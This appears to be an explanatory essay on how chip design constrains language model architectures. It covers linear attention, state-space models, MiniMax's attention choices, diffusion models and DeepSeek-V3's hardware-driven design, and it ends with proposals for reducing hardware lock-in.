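Google has also improved the TPU's vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication. It went from two limited arithmetic units per lane in TPU v2 to four general ones in Ironwood, and its registers doubled in both dimensions. If the number of lanes grew with the registers, Ironwood does about eight times as much vector arithmetic per cycle as TPU v2. Its bfloat16 matrix arithmetic also grew eightfold, so the ratio between the two has barely changed. But in FP8, Ironwood has 32 times as many matrix cells as TPU v2, so models that use low-precision formats for their large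 matrix multiplications gain much more than models that rely on other operations.

### Linear attention and state-space models

Attention is the operation that sets transformers apart, and most of their rivals replace it. For each new token, attention compares the token's query q with the keys k of all the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values v:

$$O_t=\sum_{s\le t}\text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_s$$

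Here d is the number of numbers in each key. Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a matrix S of fixed size, into which it folds each token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for one version, Lightning Attention:

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The factor γ is below 1, so old information fades. To read the state, the model multiplies it by the query.

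For example, let γ be 0.5, with two numbers in each key and one in each value. A token with key (1, 0) and value 4 gives the state (4, 0). The next token has key (0, 1) and value 6, and the state becomes (2, 6). A third, with key (1, 0) and value 10, makes it (11, 3). A query of (1, 0) now returns 11, with 10 from the third token and 1 from the first, and the model can't separate them. Full attention would still have both values in memory.

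State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state, but they use each new token to calculate how much of it to discard. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen models do the same.

Current chips suit linear attention in one respect but not in another. It should generate text much faster than full attention after a long context, because memory speed mostly limits chips at that stage and linear attention reads far less data. With 128 numbers per key and value, its state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, full attention therefore reads about 1,500 times as much data per head.

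Training is harder to speed up. Each update reads and writes every number in the state but does only about three operations on each. If the state went through HBM every time, the chip would do less than one operation per byte moved, and Ironwood needs about 310 to run at full speed. Software can keep the state on the chip and process tokens in blocks, but someone has to write and tune that software, while full attention already has it.

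Low precision can be a further obstacle, as it was for the Mamba layers that Nvidia had to run in FP8 instead of FP4.

Even so, several developers have released large models that use these methods. The table combines models from earlier sections with those described in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026).

| Model | Released | How it handles earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Seven linear layers for each layer of full attention |
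| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full attention in every layer |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 | 2025 | Mamba layers combined with attention |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Sparse attention, which reads selected parts of the text |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Three linear layers for each layer of sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 linear layers and 11 sparse ones |

By November 2026, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Rasymas, 2026) could treat fixed-size linear states as a normal part of open frontier models. Developers had built such models on GPUs optimised for transformers, which is evidence against a strict lock-in. But every model in the table still has some layers that look back at individual earlier tokens, so none relies on a compressed state alone.

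### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried full, linear and sparse attention within 18 months and was unusually open about its reasons. 李 reports that Zhong Yiran had worked on linear attention since 2021 and had tested it on models with up to 15 billion weights. In late 2023 he was looking for a company willing to try it on models with hundreds of billions. He recalls being almost certain it would work, and guesses that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, thought the odds were about even. The company still committed more than 80% of its research resources to the design.

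A model with 15 billion weights that used only linear attention performed nearly as well as a transformer. Larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so MiniMax put some full attention back. The company ran about 3,700 training experiments before training MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion weights.

MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The main problem was measuring quality. The hybrid of linear and full attention had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team designed a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not rule out other weaknesses appearing in a still larger model.

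The software was the other problem. Sun puts the theoretical point at which linear attention becomes cheaper at a few thousand tokens, which is short for a modern model. To reach it in practice, engineers would have to solve several problems:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision numbers. An earlier MiniMax model, M1, had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
- Services save the KV cache of a conversation and reuse any part of it that a new request shares. A state that has absorbed the whole text can't be cut at an earlier point, so the service has to save copies along the way.
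- Speculative decoding has a similar difficulty. When the large model rejects a proposed token, full attention just drops its key and value, but a linear layer needs its old state back.

MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives results for models of M2's design:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
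|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 26.7 | 23.8 |

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer's hybrid with sliding windows, which matched or beat full attention once each layer could learn to attend to no tokens. Sun thinks MiniMax's attempt failed because it converted models partway through training, when they had already formed the attention patterns that retrieve distant details. MiniMax's experiment is therefore weak evidence against sliding windows in general.

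Some readers took MiniMax's decision as the end of attention that needs less computation. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), written by the leader of a team that builds hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not said that. MiniMax soon confirmed this by using sparse attention in M3, which first picks out the relevant parts of the text and then applies ordinary attention to those. MiniMax changed course because AI agents accumulate very long histories. With a million tokens of text, M3 does about a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous model.

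Hardware therefore gave MiniMax reasons both for and against linear attention. The company wanted attention that used less computing and memory because both were scarce, and Sun doubts that anyone would bother with it if computing were unlimited. Immature software and poor use of GPUs then became reasons to avoid the linear version. But the argument Sun puts first is about quality, a problem that a different chip would not have fixed.

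### The advantage of existing transformers

Pretrained transformers are an obstacle to rival model families, separate from any effect of chips. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that Mamba uses less memory and generates text faster, but that researchers know far more about training transformers and can start from many pretrained ones. They converted Pythia-1B, a small transformer, into a Mamba-like model without attention. Perplexity rose slightly, from 13.86 to 14.01, but the converted model did noticeably worse on some tasks.

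Limiting a transformer's attention to a sliding window is much simpler than converting it to a linear model, and often works better. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) let each token in a transformer see only the first four tokens and the 60 most recent. With no extra training, the models kept 93.2% of their score on MMLU. Most of the converted linear models they compared kept less, after training on between 20 million and 100 billion tokens.

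Short windows failed badly when the models had to write out solutions to maths problems. One Qwen model scored 75.6% with full attention, 0% with a 64-token window and 41.7% with a 512-token window. The better of the two linear versions scored 29.6%. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues add that most software and hardware are not built for linear attention. A sliding window uses the same operations as full attention, so it is very easy to try. An alternative that needs new training and new kernels has to be clearly better to be worth the effort.

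### Diffusion language models

Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, names text diffusion as an approach researchers might neglect because it lacks efficient hardware. A text diffusion model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves all of them together over several passes, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time.

For a single user, the opposite seems to be true. One TPU 8i needs at least 11.6 milliseconds to read a model with 200 billion weights stored in FP4. Writing 256 tokens one at a time therefore takes at least 3 seconds, or at most 86 tokens a second. A diffusion model of the same size might produce those tokens as a block in 32 passes. Each pass processes all 256 tokens for one reading of the weights, which keeps the arithmetic units nearly fully busy. The block would take about 0.37 seconds, or 690 tokens a second.

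Diffusion's speed advantage disappears when the chip serves many users. An autoregressive model generating one token for each of 294 users at once could produce up to about 25,000 tokens a second in total, ignoring the KV caches. The diffusion model already keeps the chip busy with one user, so its total stays near 690 tokens a second. Diffusion on existing chips is fast for a single user but expensive, much like Groq's way of serving, and reducing the number of passes would help it more than a new kind of chip.

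Companies have tried diffusion language models on ordinary hardware. In 2025 the startup Inception launched Mercury, a commercial model that runs on Nvidia GPUs, and Google demonstrated an experimental one called Gemini Diffusion. Yazdanbakhsh offers no measurements to show that hardware holds the approach back.

### How models come to fit the chips

Google's engineers estimate that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. A chip that arrives in 2026 therefore reflects the models of 2023 or 2024. Developers design their next models to run well on it, and chip designers study those models when they plan the next chip.

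*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted a mixture-of-experts model to 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Its links to other GPUs in the same server carry 400 GB a second, compared with 900 on the H100. The network between servers is about a quarter as fast as those links in each direction.

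An export rule led DeepSeek to restrict which experts its model may combine. DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts sit on eight servers, 32 on each, and every token goes to eight experts. If those were on eight different servers, the GPU would have to send the token over the slow network eight times. Each server needs only one copy, which it passes on over its faster internal links, so DeepSeek halved the worst case by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. If the model chose experts at random, a token would go to 5.3 servers on average, so the limit also cuts typical traffic by about a quarter or more.

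Other features of DeepSeek-V3 have similar origins. The model compresses each token's keys and values into a shorter list of numbers, so its KV cache takes 70 kB per token, compared with 516 kB for Llama 3.1 405B. The team also trained it in FP8, after tests on smaller models showed that this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to bfloat16.

Zhao and colleagues report a case that comes close to the evidence Hooker says is missing, because they measured both how well an idea worked and the overhead of running it on a chip that did not support it. Their number format, LogFMT, stores logarithms. In a block of values between 0.001 and 1, the 8-bit version has levels 5.6% apart, while the levels of the most precise common FP8 layout are between 6.7% and 12.5% apart. In training tests on models with about 7 billion weights, LogFMT was more accurate than FP8 with the same number of bits.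 But the GPU's matrix units can't process it directly, and converting the numbers could add 50–100% overhead to exchanging data between chips. The team dropped the format although it worked.

MiniMax's sparse attention was also fitted to the hardware, on a smaller scale. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and lets each query read 16 of them, or 2,048 tokens. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the team chose these numbers together with the GPU kernel that picks the blocks. Large blocks let the chip do more arithmetic per byte, and picking only 16 keeps the selection fast.

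Some researchers want to change even standard parts of the transformer. Softmax and normalisation account for little of the arithmetic, but they need circuits that take up chip space matrix units could use. *LENS* (2026) proposes replacing both with learned alternatives.

Models also influence chip design. Zhao and colleagues asked for circuits that apply a separate scale factor to each small block of numbers, and they note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs now have them. Google designed TPU 8i's network largely for mixtures of experts. But chipmakers design for a new kind of model only after it has become important on older chips. LogFMT did not reach that point, but mixtures of experts did because each expert is an ordinary dense matrix.

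### Whether matrix arithmetic wins on merit

Matrix multiplication may be popular because it is a good way to compute, and not because GPUs happened to exist. It reuses each number many times, so it runs efficiently on any chip that keeps most of its data in a separate memory. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) accepts that the match with GPUs explains why these algorithms scaled so well, but suggests that algorithms designed around the physics of silicon circuits could scale further. That is possible, but the neuromorphic chips that try something similar have so far saved energy mainly on small jobs with sparse signals.

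Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, makes a much stronger claim than Hooker. Seol argues that fast matrix arithmetic made the transformer the easiest choice for text, images and sound alike, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The brain uses differently built regions for different tasks. Seol calls the uniformity of current models a structural error and proposes a system of differently built modules instead. The evidence from AI is that convolutional networks did well on images with a fraction of the data that later designs needed. This shows that built-in structure can reduce the data a model needs, but not that it still performs better when data is plentiful. Current models could equally be uniform because transformers work well everywhere.

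Programmable chips weaken the lock-in too. GPUs run any code, and TPU software supports far more operations in 2026 than it did in 2023. AI agents can now write kernels that beat hand-written ones on average, which should make new operations easier to try. This helps only when software is the problem, and a capsule layer would leave most of a TPU's array idle even with a good kernel.

How strongly chips lock in research therefore depends on how far an idea departs from dense matrices. The lock-in is weak among models that use dense matrices, since developers moved between full, linear and sparse attention within two years. It is probably strong for models whose operations leave the matrix units idle, but there is little direct evidence either way, because few people train such models at a size where they could compete.

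### Proposed remedies

Hooker wants long-term public and private funding for hardware with no immediate market, such as analogue, optical and neuromorphic chips. Her examples, from 2018, are a $1.5 billion commitment to microelectronics research by the US defence research agency DARPA and a $47 billion semiconductor fund announced by China. She doubted that even these sums would be enough, because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. In 2026, AMD paid about twice as much for Taalas as DARPA had committed to its programme.

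She also wants software that lets researchers cheaply compare an algorithm on several kinds of chip, languages that describe a calculation without tying it to one kind, and tools that tune code automatically. Progress has been fastest in software, as AI-written kernels show.

Yazdanbakhsh suggests that chips combine fixed units for common operations with a flexible engine for new ones, even at some loss of efficiency. Google has moved slightly in this direction with its more general vector units and SparseCores. Yazdanbakhsh also wants designers to cut the hardware cycle from years to months, and researchers to publish negative results and state the hardware needs of each new model.

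That last proposal would be more useful if researchers reported each new design's quality both at the same number of operations as a transformer and at the same cost on a real chip. A design that does well on the first measure but badly on the second, as LogFMT did, is a candidate for hardware support, while one that does badly on both probably isn't.

Small experiments can't settle the matter, though. MiniMax's hybrid looked as good as full attention until the models became very large, and another design might look poor until then. A design that runs ten times slower than attention needs ten times the machine time for the same test, and no company has an obvious reason to pay for it. Public money might do more good paying for a few large training runs of promising but slow designs than funding new chips before anyone knows which models need them.
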